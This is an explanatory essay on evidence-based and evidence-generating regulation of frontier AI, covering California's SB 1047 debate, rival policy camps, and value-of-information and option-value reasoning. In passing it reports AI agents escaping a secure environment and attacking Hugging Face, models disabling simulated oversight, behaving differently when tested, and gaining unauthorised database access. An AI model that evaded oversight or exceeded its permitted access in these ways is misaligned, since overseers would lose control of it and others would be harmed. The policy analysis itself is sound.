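# Evidence-Based and Evidence-Generating Regulation of Frontier AI

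## What evidence-based AI policy is

Evidence-based policy is the view that policy choices should rest on systematic evidence about problems and remedies. Hardly anyone objects to this in principle, but people disagree about what counts as evidence and how much of it a government needs before it acts. Artificial intelligence adds a further difficulty because the handful of companies that build the most capable systems also hold most of the facts about them.

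### An idea from medicine

The term "evidence-based" comes from medicine. *Exploring the impact of providing evidence-based medicine training to service users* traces the modern movement to Archie Cochrane, a British doctor who argued in the early 1970s that health services should offer the treatments that research had shown to work. Through the 1980s, David Sackett and a team at McMaster University in Canada turned this idea into a method clinicians could use. "Evidence-based medicine" first appeared in print in 1991, according to *Evidence-Based Medicine*, a review of the movement's history. A year later, a working group led by Sackett and his colleague Gordon Guyatt published a manifesto. *The need for a rationalist turn in evidence-based medicine* recounts that the group wanted doctors to rely less on intuition, unsystematic experience and reasoning from how a disease works, and more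 on clinical research.

Sackett defined evidence-based medicine as "the conscientious, explicit, and judicious use of current best evidence" in the care of patients. The definition requires the best evidence available rather than proof, because a doctor with a sick patient must decide what to do today, even if the decision is to wait.

Medicine also ranks its evidence. *Evidence-based orthopaedics* describes the usual ranking as a pyramid. Expert opinion and individual observation sit near the bottom. Randomised controlled trials, which assign treatment by chance, sit above them, and systematic reviews, which pool many studies, are at the top. Health policy has a formal grading scheme, GRADE, for deciding how far to trust a body of research.

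AI policy has no such scheme. The nearest substitute is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis by Bengio, Clare and colleagues. It is the second edition of a series that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in Britain. Over 100 experts contributed to the report, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. It makes no policy recommendations.

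### Governments take it up

President Trump signed the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act in 2019. It requires US federal agencies to plan how they will build evidence, to share non-sensitive data with researchers and to appoint an official to oversee the evaluation of their programmes. In 2021, a Biden administration memorandum committed agencies to decisions "guided by the best available science and data".

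These measures bind agencies but give no official a right to see a company's test results, so much of what an agency knows when it writes a rule on AI comes from outside, through public comments. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) covers 2,664 substantive comments across 40 federal dockets (the public files on proposed rules and requests for information). "Honest brokers" are commenters whose evidence widens the range of options, unlike those who bring evidence for a policy they already favour. The paper also highlights "information capture", in which regulated firms gain control of a decision through the volume and technical difficulty of what they submit.

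What an agency accepts as evidence depends on its field. Health officials look for randomised trials or, failing those, observational data. Economic officials also use theory and forecasts, and it is accepted practice for a central bank to set interest rates based on projected inflation for the next year. AI has no settled standard. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that the science of AI is too immature for medicine's standard, so they accept modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and historical comparison alongside observed harms. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the same month he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI models.

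Later disputes depend heavily on the choice of standard. Much of the argument about future AI risk is based on how the systems work, and the 1992 manifesto told doctors to trust that kind of reasoning less. Someone who applies the standard of a drug trial to AI will find little evidence of severe risk, while someone who applies the standard of a central bank may find quite a lot, even in the same studies.

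### Frontier AI and the evidence about it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and produce images, whereas older systems did a single job. The companies that train frontier models, here called developers, include Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in the United States and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent in China. Few companies build leading models from scratch because doing so costs hundreds of millions of dollars. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

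Evidence about these models comes in several kinds, and they differ in who can collect them.

- Test results. Developers put a model through set tasks before release. In 2025 several of them tested whether new models could help a novice develop biological weapons, could not rule it out, and released the models with extra safeguards.
- Usage data. Anthropic sorts its users' queries into clusters and publishes statistics, under the name Economic Index, on what people do with its models. Only the company that runs a service has the complete logs.
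- Incidents. In July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI, meaning systems that plan and act with little supervision, got out of a supposedly secure internal environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, report.
- Experiments on people. In one study a conversation with an AI system shifted people's beliefs about the answers to trivia questions by 17 percentage points. A conversation with another person shifted them by 9.
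- Forecasts. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development has drawn up four scenarios for AI in 2030, which run from stagnation to a sharp acceleration.
- Expert judgement. Asked whether humans might lose control of AI systems altogether, some specialists consider an outcome as bad as extinction plausible and others dismiss it.

Current policy relies most on test results, which are less reliable than they appear. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict what it will do in use. They cite a study in which researchers tuned language models to sound warmer. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests barely changed. Some models can also detect when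 they are being tested and may behave differently as a result.

Even a sound test may measure the wrong thing. Showing that a model can explain a dangerous laboratory procedure does not show how much more it helps than a textbook and a search engine. Measuring this marginal risk, the risk an AI system adds beyond what existing tools already make possible, requires a comparison group without access to the model.

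### The evidence dilemma

Governments can rarely wait until such questions are settled. Bengio and colleagues call this problem the evidence dilemma. A government that acts early on weak evidence may adopt measures that do nothing or do harm, and may then be stuck with them, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious damage. The dilemma arises because the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while studies of their effects take longer and major legislation usually takes years.

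Others have adopted the idea with different emphases. In its summary, the United Nations panel stresses the danger of delay, since evidence may arrive too late to use. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) keep both sides of the dilemma in *Trust but Verify*, a study of California's frontier AI law. The two-sided version is more useful because, if delay were the only danger, policymakers would simply need to act quickly.

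The dilemma is sharper for some risks than for others. The table shows what Bengio and colleagues found in their review of research published before December 2025.

| Risk | What the evidence shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Fake images, voices and video used for fraud or abuse | Many documented cases; in a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said someone had generated intimate images of them without consent | How common and how severe the harm is overall |
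| Cyberattacks | Criminal and state-linked groups use AI in their operations; in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software | Whether attackers or defenders gain more |
| Manipulation | In experiments AI persuades at least as well as non-expert humans | How strong the effect is outside the laboratory |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Models can supply expert-level laboratory instructions | How far the difficulty of getting and handling materials still stops people |
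| Jobs | No effect on total employment so far; some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing | How large future losses will be, on which economists disagree |
| Loss of control | In laboratory settings models have disabled simulated oversight | Whether future systems will have the ability and the tendency to do it in earnest |

Bengio and colleagues regard the evidence on AI-generated media and on cybersecurity as robust. The evidence on loss of control is the least robust, resting mostly on theory, modelling and laboratory work, and the evidence on jobs and biological weapons falls in between. "Robust" here means that the harm certainly happens, not that anyone has measured it well. Victims of AI-assisted fraud are often too embarrassed to report it, and most of the figures on fakes come from collections of reported cases, which grow with press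 attention as well as with the harm.

The table is also out of date. In November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that risks once thought hypothetical had become documented concerns, since models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The attack on Hugging Face happened the same year. AI systems have now escaped their confines in the real world, not only in staged experiments. These incidents do not amount to loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, which requires that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly.

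### What nobody knows and what only the developer knows

A gap in the evidence can have two causes, which call for different remedies. The first is that nobody has the facts. No one, including the developer, can yet reliably trace why a large model gives a particular answer or guarantee that it will never behave in a given harmful way.

Developers know other facts that governments mostly do not, including what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up along the way and how the model did on internal tests. Economists call this an information asymmetry. Bengio and colleagues grant that companies have legitimate reasons for keeping some of this to themselves, such as protecting intellectual property and the security of their models. They add that withholding information about training data can also conceal the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material.

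In many fields, such as chemistry, an outsider could get around the problem by repeating the work. But a university cannot rerun a training process whose cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. It also cannot examine the unreleased models that developers use internally, which are often more capable than anything the public can buy. Governments are not much better placed. The United Nations panel judges that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model.

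A duty to disclose can reduce an information asymmetry, but when nobody has established a fact, a government has to run the test itself or get someone else to run it.

### Rules that produce evidence

Evidence-generating regulation consists of rules whose main purpose is to produce information for later decisions. Bommasani and colleagues recommend several forms of "evidence-generating policy", and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on transparency in frontier AI, is an attempt at it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, prefer the name "evidence-seeking" and list 15 such policies. Nine require documentation of things such as the results of a risk assessment, the computing power a developer uses or its procedure for shutting a model down. The list also includes government research institutes, incident reports and protection for employees who reveal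 violations. By their tally in February 2025, before SB 53, the European Union had nine of the 15 fully in place and the United States had one.

The same paper distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. This distinction is central to much of the later debate. Casper and colleagues use food as an example. A ban on an ingredient is substantive because it changes what a manufacturer may sell. A requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation because the manufacturer may keep selling the same food but has to find out what is in it and tell the buyer. In AI, a ban on releasing models that can design pathogens would be substantive, while a requirement to test for that ability and report the result would be process regulation.

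The line between regulating a developer's process and limiting what it may sell is not always clear. If a law makes release conditional on a test result, the duty to test also limits what the developer may sell. Process regulation and evidence-generating regulation are also not quite the same. A rule that developers must train their staff in security regulates process but may give the government no information, while a state laboratory that studies released models produces evidence without regulating anyone.

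### From a fact inside a company to a public decision

Suppose a developer's new model could help a novice make a dangerous virus. For that to influence policy, someone at the company first has to decide to look for it, pay for a test good enough to find it, and record the result. The company, or an employee if the company won't, then has to disclose the result to a regulator or the public. An outsider with enough access and skill needs to check the claim, since the developer has an interest in how its own results come out. Some of the detail will stay secret, and part of it should, because a full account of the test might help someone make the virus.

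The finding can be lost at any of these points, and a government that hears nothing cannot tell whether the test found no danger, the company withheld the result, or nobody ran the test. If the finding does reach an official, they have to decide whether it justifies restricting the model, requiring more tests, or leaving the developer alone, and they may lack the legal power to act on it.

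## The dispute over whether evidence must come before regulation

In 2024 California's legislature tried to give officials that power by passing Senate Bill 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have let the state sue a developer for releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, though no model had yet caused one. Governor Newsom vetoed it. Much of the later argument about evidence and AI regulation goes back to this bill.

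### What SB 1047 required

The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train, along with large modifications of them. Its target was what the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) called "critical harm": mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and other harms of similar size. Developers would have had to:

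- before training, secure the model against theft, build a way to shut it down completely and publish a safety protocol, with redactions where necessary;
- before release, test whether the model could cause critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests;
- every year from 2026, hire an independent auditor and publish a redacted version of the audit;
- within 72 hours of learning of a safety incident, report it to the state's Attorney General.

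The bill also protected whistleblowers and prohibited releasing any model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. That prohibition is substantive regulation, but most of the bill's other provisions are process regulation, which would have produced information even if the risks had turned out to be small.

### The letters and the veto

Eight Democratic members of Congress from California opposed the bill. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August 2024 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models led to mass casualties, but "ample evidence" of discrimination and misinformation, which she thought the bill largely ignored. On 15 August, all eight wrote to Newsom, complaining that the bill was skewed toward "extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks" (quoted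 in Roll Call, *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*, 2024).

Lofgren's second objection gets less attention but is stronger. The bill required developers to test for critical harm, but no standardised tests could establish it, and some of the official guidance the bill relied on did not exist yet. Developers would have been liable for misjudging harms they could not reliably measure. This is a good argument against the liability but a weaker one against the testing, since tests are unlikely to improve if nobody has to run them.

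On 19 August, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two of the bill's firmest opponents, told the speaker of the state Assembly that there was "simply a lack of evidentiary basis" for such a restrictive law. In the same letter, they welcomed some of the bill's evidence-generating provisions, namely the whistleblower protections and public reporting requirements, which they expected to shed light on the "true risks" of frontier systems.

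Newsom's veto of 29 September was only partly a demand for evidence, though people often cite it as one. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He objected mainly that the bill selected models by cost and computing power, which would burden harmless uses of large models and miss small, specialised models that might be just as dangerous. He did insist that any law rest on "empirical evidence and science", including an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. But such an analysis is a study of where the technology is heading, which is closer to a forecast than to a count of past harms.

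In a statement on the California State Senate website, Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and he rejected any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis. Newsom enlisted the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others to produce the missing analysis, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Their work became the California report on frontier AI.

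### The case for a high standard

Five days before the veto, Li and sixteen other academics published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), a short statement on how evidence should guide AI policy. It says that "if policymakers pursue highly committal policy", the evidence for the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". Readers tend to forget that this standard was proposed for highly committal policy. The statement does not define "highly committal", but a licensing scheme would presumably qualify and a duty to publish test results presumably would not.

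Those who want evidence before regulation argue that a law passed without a clear understanding of the risk can easily do more harm than good. They cite the computing thresholds in American and European policy, where they found "no solid evidence behind these numbers". A legislature that picks the wrong threshold burdens the wrong companies and leaves the dangerous models unregulated.

They asked for studies of how much risk AI adds beyond existing tools such as search engines, across a long list of harms that included extreme ones. They wanted more transparency, perhaps including a registry of capable models, and an early-warning system, because they thought much riskier models were likely in the near future. They also proposed a blueprint that would match possible findings to policy responses in advance, so that people who disagree about what will happen could still agree on what to do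 if it does. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, pointed out at the time that the blueprint closely resembled the if-then commitments that people worried about catastrophe had been promoting for a year.

Martin Casado, who opposed SB 1047 and is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, took a harder line. *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (Casado, 2024) argued that governments should leave existing rules alone until they understand the marginal risks of AI "relative to existing computer systems". Casado reasoned that existing law covers most of what people fear, because AI systems are computer systems and computer crime is already illegal. He thought new rules made sense only where the technology brought something new, as internet worms once did. He added that the alarmists had a poor record. People had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous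 to release, but far more powerful models had since been in use for years with, in his view, minimal effect on security.

Casado defines marginal risk more narrowly than the academics, who mean the extra risk over a search engine, whether large or small. He means a new class of risk that requires a fundamental shift in policy, so a model that made a familiar crime ten times more common might not count. He also did not say who should do the research, or what should happen if developers decline to help with it. SB 1047 itself contained a version of the marginal-risk test, because its definition of critical harm excluded harm from information "otherwise reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person".

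Fortune (2024) reported that Casado admitted on a conference stage that a venture capitalist has a bias and "should not drive the conversation", although he had been driving it in the fight over the bill. His firm, a16z, still makes the same demand in its roadmap for federal legislation, under which any new law would have to define the marginal risk it addresses. Casado discusses the roadmap in a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*.

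### Narayanan and Kapoor on probability and legitimacy

Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan, one of the seventeen academics, and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed argument for restraint in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight Institute. They argue that AI will spread and transform society gradually, as electricity did, rather than escape human control.

One objection to regulating before there is evidence is that the probability of an AI catastrophe cannot be estimated reliably. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from a record of similar accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from an exact model of the game. There is no such record or model for an AI catastrophe. Forecasters' percentages are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude, so a cost-benefit calculation based on one of them roughly reproduces the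 opinion behind it. The costs of acting are just as uncertain. Licensing might reduce the danger, or it might concentrate AI in a few firms and leave society more fragile.

The second step concerns legitimacy. They argue that in a liberal democracy, the state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They report that this principle, more than money, motivated many of the scholars who opposed SB 1047. Under this principle, the standard of proof depends on how much a policy restricts freedom, so a ban needs a justification that sceptics can accept, while a research grant hardly needs one.

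Narayanan and Kapoor still do not recommend waiting. They call a risk "speculative" when nobody knows whether it is zero but research could find out. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements settled which. They put catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend with disastrous results, in the same category. They therefore argue that governments should make reducing the uncertainty a policy goal by funding research, monitoring how people use AI and how it fails, and telling researchers which evidence would be useful. They would also judge every AI policy partly by its effect on what society can learn. They consider transparency rules, incident reporting and whistleblower protection worth having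 whatever AI turns out to be.

The asteroid is a slightly awkward example because its orbit stayed much the same while astronomers measured it, whereas developers replace their models every few months. A reassuring result about this year's systems is weak evidence about next year's, so governments might have to keep investigating this question indefinitely.

The pair returned to the subject in May 2026 with an essay against "extraordinary" intervention, which the Berkman Klein Center featured in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). According to the blogger Stephen Downes, who disagrees with them, they object that such interventions restrict activity because of anticipated rather than demonstrated harms, limit the liberty of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypass the normal processes of government.

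### The reply: evidence is skewed, and some rules produce it

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell wrote their 2025 paper in response to this whole group, including Lofgren, Newsom, Casado and the seventeen academics. They accept that policy needs evidence but argue that the existing evidence is lopsided, so a government that simply follows it will systematically neglect some problems.

The evidence is skewed partly because companies publish what suits them and partly because some harms are hard to measure. A developer can train a model not to insult an ethnic group and confirm the improvement with a test, while the model still expresses subtler prejudices that are much harder to test for. Researchers' backgrounds also contribute to the skew. Casper and colleagues note that fairness studies concentrate on race and gender as Western countries understand them, and pay less attention to caste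 or to India's 22 official languages. They also cite an analysis of 100 influential machine-learning papers, in which performance-related values heavily outnumbered user rights and ethical principles.

All of these biases make AI look safer than it is, and the list would be more convincing if it included some that make it look more dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that the evidence is skewed, but they describe a bias in that other direction. They say that safety research concentrates on what models could do in the wrong hands, and that there is a "striking dearth" of knowledge about what criminals actually do with them.

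The argument from rare disasters is stronger. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say people discounted the safety warnings before the tenth partly because of this record. Yet a spacecraft with a one-in-ten chance of destruction on each flight would still complete nine flights about 39% of the time. A short run without disaster is therefore weak evidence of safety, and AI has had a short run. Transformer put the same point more bluntly, saying that ideally nobody will ever have direct evidence of an AI catastrophe because none will have happened.

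Casper and colleagues argue that whether evidence must come first depends on the kind of rule. They concede that thin evidence can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive regulation, such as a ban on a model. But they think it is a reason to hurry process regulation, such as a registration requirement, whose purpose is to gather evidence. A government that bans a harmless model deprives society of it, but if the government only requires registration, the developer fills in some forms and the government learns that the model is harmless.

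They anticipate two objections. The first is cost, and they reply that the leading developers have already promised to do much of this voluntarily. The second is the slippery slope, since information gathered now may justify restrictions later. They reply that legislators would then be acting on evidence, which is what the other side says it wants.

Casper and colleagues answer the objection about cost too quickly. They call the downside of a registration rule "practically negligible", which seems fair, but they are about as confident about independent risk assessments and continuous monitoring, without estimating what either would cost. Their distinction between two kinds of rule also doesn't settle the dispute over SB 1047, which combined both.

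### Tobacco and fossil fuels

The most provocative part of the paper is about how tobacco companies, and later fossil fuel companies, spent decades insisting that the science was too uncertain to act on. Casper and colleagues print three unlabelled quotations, which are quite hard to tell apart, and invite the reader to guess the sources. One comes from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper by Fred Singer against action on climate change, and one from the 2024 congressional letter about SB 1047.

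The exercise shows that a call for more evidence sounds the same whether or not the speaker is sincere, so officials should look at who benefits from delay. The paper adds that five of the seventeen academics had industry affiliations that their article did not disclose. The exercise also shows that such calls have delayed action before. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later described the demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay".

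The comparison with the tobacco industry does not show that the AI sceptics are wrong, because removing the subject of a quotation also removes the reasons behind it. The congressional passage ends with the remark that "current evidence suggests otherwise". In Lofgren's letter to Wiener, the same remark is about restrictions on open-source models and is based on a federal report, published a month earlier, that studied the question and advised against restrictions for now. The tobacco industry did not usually have support from the government's own review.

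The evidence also differed. By 1965 researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer in large numbers of patients, and the industry was trying to cast doubt on harm that had already happened. In 2024 no comparable evidence linked AI to mass casualties. Climate change and ozone depletion are closer parallels because, as Casper and colleagues note, scientists predicted the damage before anyone detected it.

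Another difference is that tobacco executives did not warn people about cigarettes, while several heads of AI companies have warned loudly about AI. Hiscott (2025) concedes this in *Smokescreen*, though she otherwise endorses the comparison. She offers the cynical explanation that executives who stress the danger make themselves look like the only people able to manage it and so gain influence over their own regulation. That may be true of some of them, but this strategy differs from denial and would call for different safeguards.

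Another problem is that each side has chosen historical cases that support its position. Tobacco and fossil fuels are famous because the people who raised the alarm were right. A fair test would also count the alarms that came to nothing, including Casado's example of GPT-2.

### Common ground in 2025

In July 2025 all seventeen academics and three others published a second article, this time in *Science*. They no longer asked for "a high evidentiary standard". Bommasani explained in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) that their central idea was now that policy can speed up evidence production, so that governments are not "paralyzed by the lack of high-quality evidence". He also acknowledged that people had used the desire for evidence "to stymie governance" in the past, the point Casper and colleagues had made that February.

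The two sides' proposals also moved closer together. The 2024 article called for transparency and incident reporting but, as Casper and colleagues complained, gave regulators no particular role in them. In 2025 the group asked policymakers to require more disclosure from the major companies, encourage outside testing before release and protect independent researchers from legal threats. Most of these proposals could have come from the other side. In the California report, which shares several authors with the *Science* article, Bommasani and colleagues give another reason not to wait. They argue that early choices about a technology and its rules tend to lock in later ones.

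The camps still disagree about substantive rules. Casper and colleagues leave open restricting a model on incomplete evidence if the danger is grave enough. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to ruling that out when the danger is speculative. Neither side has quantified how much evidence would be enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more evidence will end the disagreement, because the two camps fear different dangers, and a remedy for one can make the other worse. People who fear an uncontrollable AI want few companies to have it and governments to watch those companies closely, while people who fear concentrated power want many to have it. A well-documented case of a model deceiving its makers would strengthen the first group's argument for central control, but the second group would see an engineering fault that more independent researchers should be free to study.

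### Is gathering evidence too slow?

Another group thinks both camps underestimate how long governments take to act. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal published through the legal research institute LawAI, starts from the same uncertainty as both camps but focuses on institutions. A government needs years to hire experts, write procedures and acquire legal powers, so if it begins only when evidence of dangerous abilities arrives, it will have nobody able to use that evidence. Transformer similarly argued in 2024 that if a law takes another 24 months after a model crosses a danger line, it may come too late.

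This argument for building capacity early is compatible with a high standard for using that capacity. Others go further. In September 2026 Wiener and other legislators, including Alex Bores, who wrote New York's first AI safety bill, called for slower development at frontier companies. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed a letter asking for the same, Mission Local reports, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants a complete pause. They consider a duty to test and report insufficient, because a developer can fulfil it while building the next model faster than anyone can study the last one. Slowing down is also among the most committal AI policies, so it conflicts directly with the standard the academics set in 2024.

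### How each side reads the events of 2026

Wiener regards the break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 as vindication. He told Mission Local that critics had called his concerns science fiction, and "it turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong". Bores also called the veto of SB 1047 a mistake, arguing that a country should plan its defences before an attack. OpenAI had opposed the bill but now wants California to strengthen the weaker law that replaced it.

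Wiener is partly right. Autonomous systems escaped their confinement and attacked another company, a scenario many of his opponents had treated as too remote to legislate for. But Lofgren's 2024 claim was about mass casualties, and the incident caused none. It is strong evidence that developers can temporarily lose control of their systems, but much weaker evidence about how bad the consequences could be.

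He also believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He has a decent case, because the bill defined a safety incident to include a model acting autonomously "other than at the request of a user", or a critical failure of the controls on it, and did not exempt incidents during tests. However, the incident also had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm, meaning mass deaths or damage on the scale of half a billion dollars, and OpenAI could have disputed whether it did. The ban on unsafe releases would not have helped, since it did not apply to models a developer was still evaluating. The annual audits might have helped, because they would have started in January.

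Lofgren and Khanna told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing the bill. Most of the other signatories declined to comment or did not reply. Lofgren and Khanna's position is fairly consistent, because a lack of evidence was never their only objection. When Newsom vetoed the bill, Lofgren said that a framework for AI risk should rest on "empirical data" and that the matter belonged to the federal government (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). More AI incidents would not weaken the second reason, although Congress has still not passed a comprehensive AI law.

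Khanna blames the OpenAI incident on reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for success. He now wants a federal AI safety institute with authority to regulate the method. Depending on the details, that could be more intrusive than anything in the bill he opposed.

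## When to regulate, wait or pay for more information

Neither camp in the dispute over SB 1047 said how much evidence would justify a rule. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, offers a way to work this out. The answer depends on what the rule costs, how bad and how likely the harm would be, and what the government could still learn before it decides.

### The value of information

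Suppose a strict rule on frontier AI would cost society $10 billion and guard against a risk that has a 10% probability of being real. If the risk is real, it will cause $80 billion in damage without the rule and none with it. A government that cares only about average outcomes would compare the cost of the rule with the expected harm without it, which is 10% of $80 billion, or $8 billion. The rule would be worth adopting only if the probability were above 12.5%, the point at which the expected harm equals the cost.

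But the government may not have to choose yet. The value of information is how much learning something before choosing would reduce expected loss. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) has a similar definition, the amount by which a signal could reduce expected loss if someone used it optimally. Optimal use matters here because a test result does no good if officials ignore it.

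An investigation that settled the question with certainty would find no risk nine times out of ten, and the government would do nothing. One time out of ten it would find a real risk, and the government would impose the rule at a cost of 10. The expected cost would fall from 8 to 1, so the investigation is worth 7.

Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a test catches 70% of real risks and gives a false alarm in 20% of harmless cases. It would sound an alarm a quarter of the time, and most alarms would be false. But an alarm would still raise the probability of a real risk from 10% to 28%, well above break-even, while a clean result would lower it to 4%. The government should therefore regulate only after an alarm. On average, it would pay 2.5 for the rule and suffer 2.4 from real risks that the test misses. The total is 4.9, so the test is worth 3.1.

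| What happens before the government chooses | Expected cost | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|
| It learns nothing | 8 | 0 |
| It learns for certain whether the risk is real | 1 | 7 |
| It sees every result of the imperfect test | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| The developer withholds half of all alarms | 6.45 | 1.55 |
| It sees every result, but a quarter of real risks strike first | about 6.1 | about 1.9 |

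Withholding half of the alarms halves the value of the test. A government that hears no alarm should then put the probability that the risk is real at about 7% instead of 4%. Delay also reduces the test's value. If a quarter of real risks cause harm before the result arrives, a temporary restriction that prevented this harm would be worthwhile at a cost below about 1.2.

These numbers support Casper and colleagues' argument that thin evidence is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner. A duty to test is worthwhile if it costs less than 3.1, even though the strict rule is not yet worth 10. But the test is worth 3.1 only if the government regulates after an alarm. It could commit to doing so by setting a trigger in advance.

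The same test would not be worth paying for to anyone with a strong opinion, because no result would change what they do. Someone who starts out believing that the probability is below about 4% would not regulate even after an alarm, and someone who starts above about 28% would regulate even after a clean result. Moderately good evidence may therefore fail to bring the two groups to agreement, even if both sincerely ask for it.

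### Irreversible choices

Information is especially valuable before an irreversible choice. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered plans for a ring road around Paris that would run through public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they do not mind risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility*, argued for more caution about activities that irreversibly damage the environment. Both papers involve option value, the extra value of keeping a choice open while there is still something to learn.

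The OECD handbook *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* illustrates the value of waiting with a forest that may or may not contain valuable genetic information. Preserving the forest permanently yields 320 if it does and 60 if it does not. Preserving it for now and clearing it later for farmland yields 140 either way. If the two outcomes are equally likely, committing to permanent preservation is worth 190 on average. Waiting to find out before deciding is worth 230 on average, because the owner can still clear the forest if it turns out not to contain the information.

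This works only if the owner learns something. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that option value in a yes-or-no choice like this can't exceed the value of the information. Option value is also easy to overrate. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which it justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than valuing the forest properly.

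Both regulating AI and waiting to regulate it can have irreversible effects. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies. But companies cannot recover the money they spend complying with a rule that turns out to be a mistake. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, observed that these two kinds of irreversibility "work in opposite directions", since lasting damage is a reason to act early and unrecoverable costs are a reason to wait.

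Pindyck's numerical example shows how easily the better choice can change. A policy costs $2 billion, none of it recoverable, and prevents pollution that would do an expected $2.5 billion of damage. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours adopting it at once. But if the government can wait ten years to learn whether the pollution is more or less harmful than it thought, waiting is better by $87 million, because half of the time the government discovers that it need not spend the $2 billion. If 1% of the pollutant disappears each year instead of 2%, the damage lasts longer and acting at once is better by $162 million.

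Pindyck also found that greater uncertainty about the damage strengthens the case for waiting when the average damage stays the same. This finding does not apply directly to an AI catastrophe. In his model, pollution builds up slowly and adopting the policy ten years later still does some good, so a government that waits and gets bad news can respond.

In climate policy, waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while early action is better if learning is slow and the climate may soon pass a tipping point, according to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026). Frontier AI looks more like the second situation because the systems change faster than researchers can study them. That favours early action against harms that are hard to reverse, preferably through rules that are easy to repeal or that expire on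 a set date.

### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a blunter way of dealing with irreversible harm. Its strong form is that society should slow down any activity that could cause irreparable harm until people know more about it. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and executives called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. *The right way to regulate AI*, an opinion article in the Oman Observer, describes them as following this principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment contains a weaker version, which states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

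The main objection to the strong version of the precautionary principle is that precaution can also cause harm. Slowing AI down might delay a medical treatment or leave a hospital with weaker defences against hackers, and any resulting deaths would be irreversible too. Applied consistently, the principle would forbid both the technology and the restriction on it. Even the prospect of regulation can discourage innovation. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites a study in which patenting of implants fell by 35% after it emerged that product liability law might be extended.

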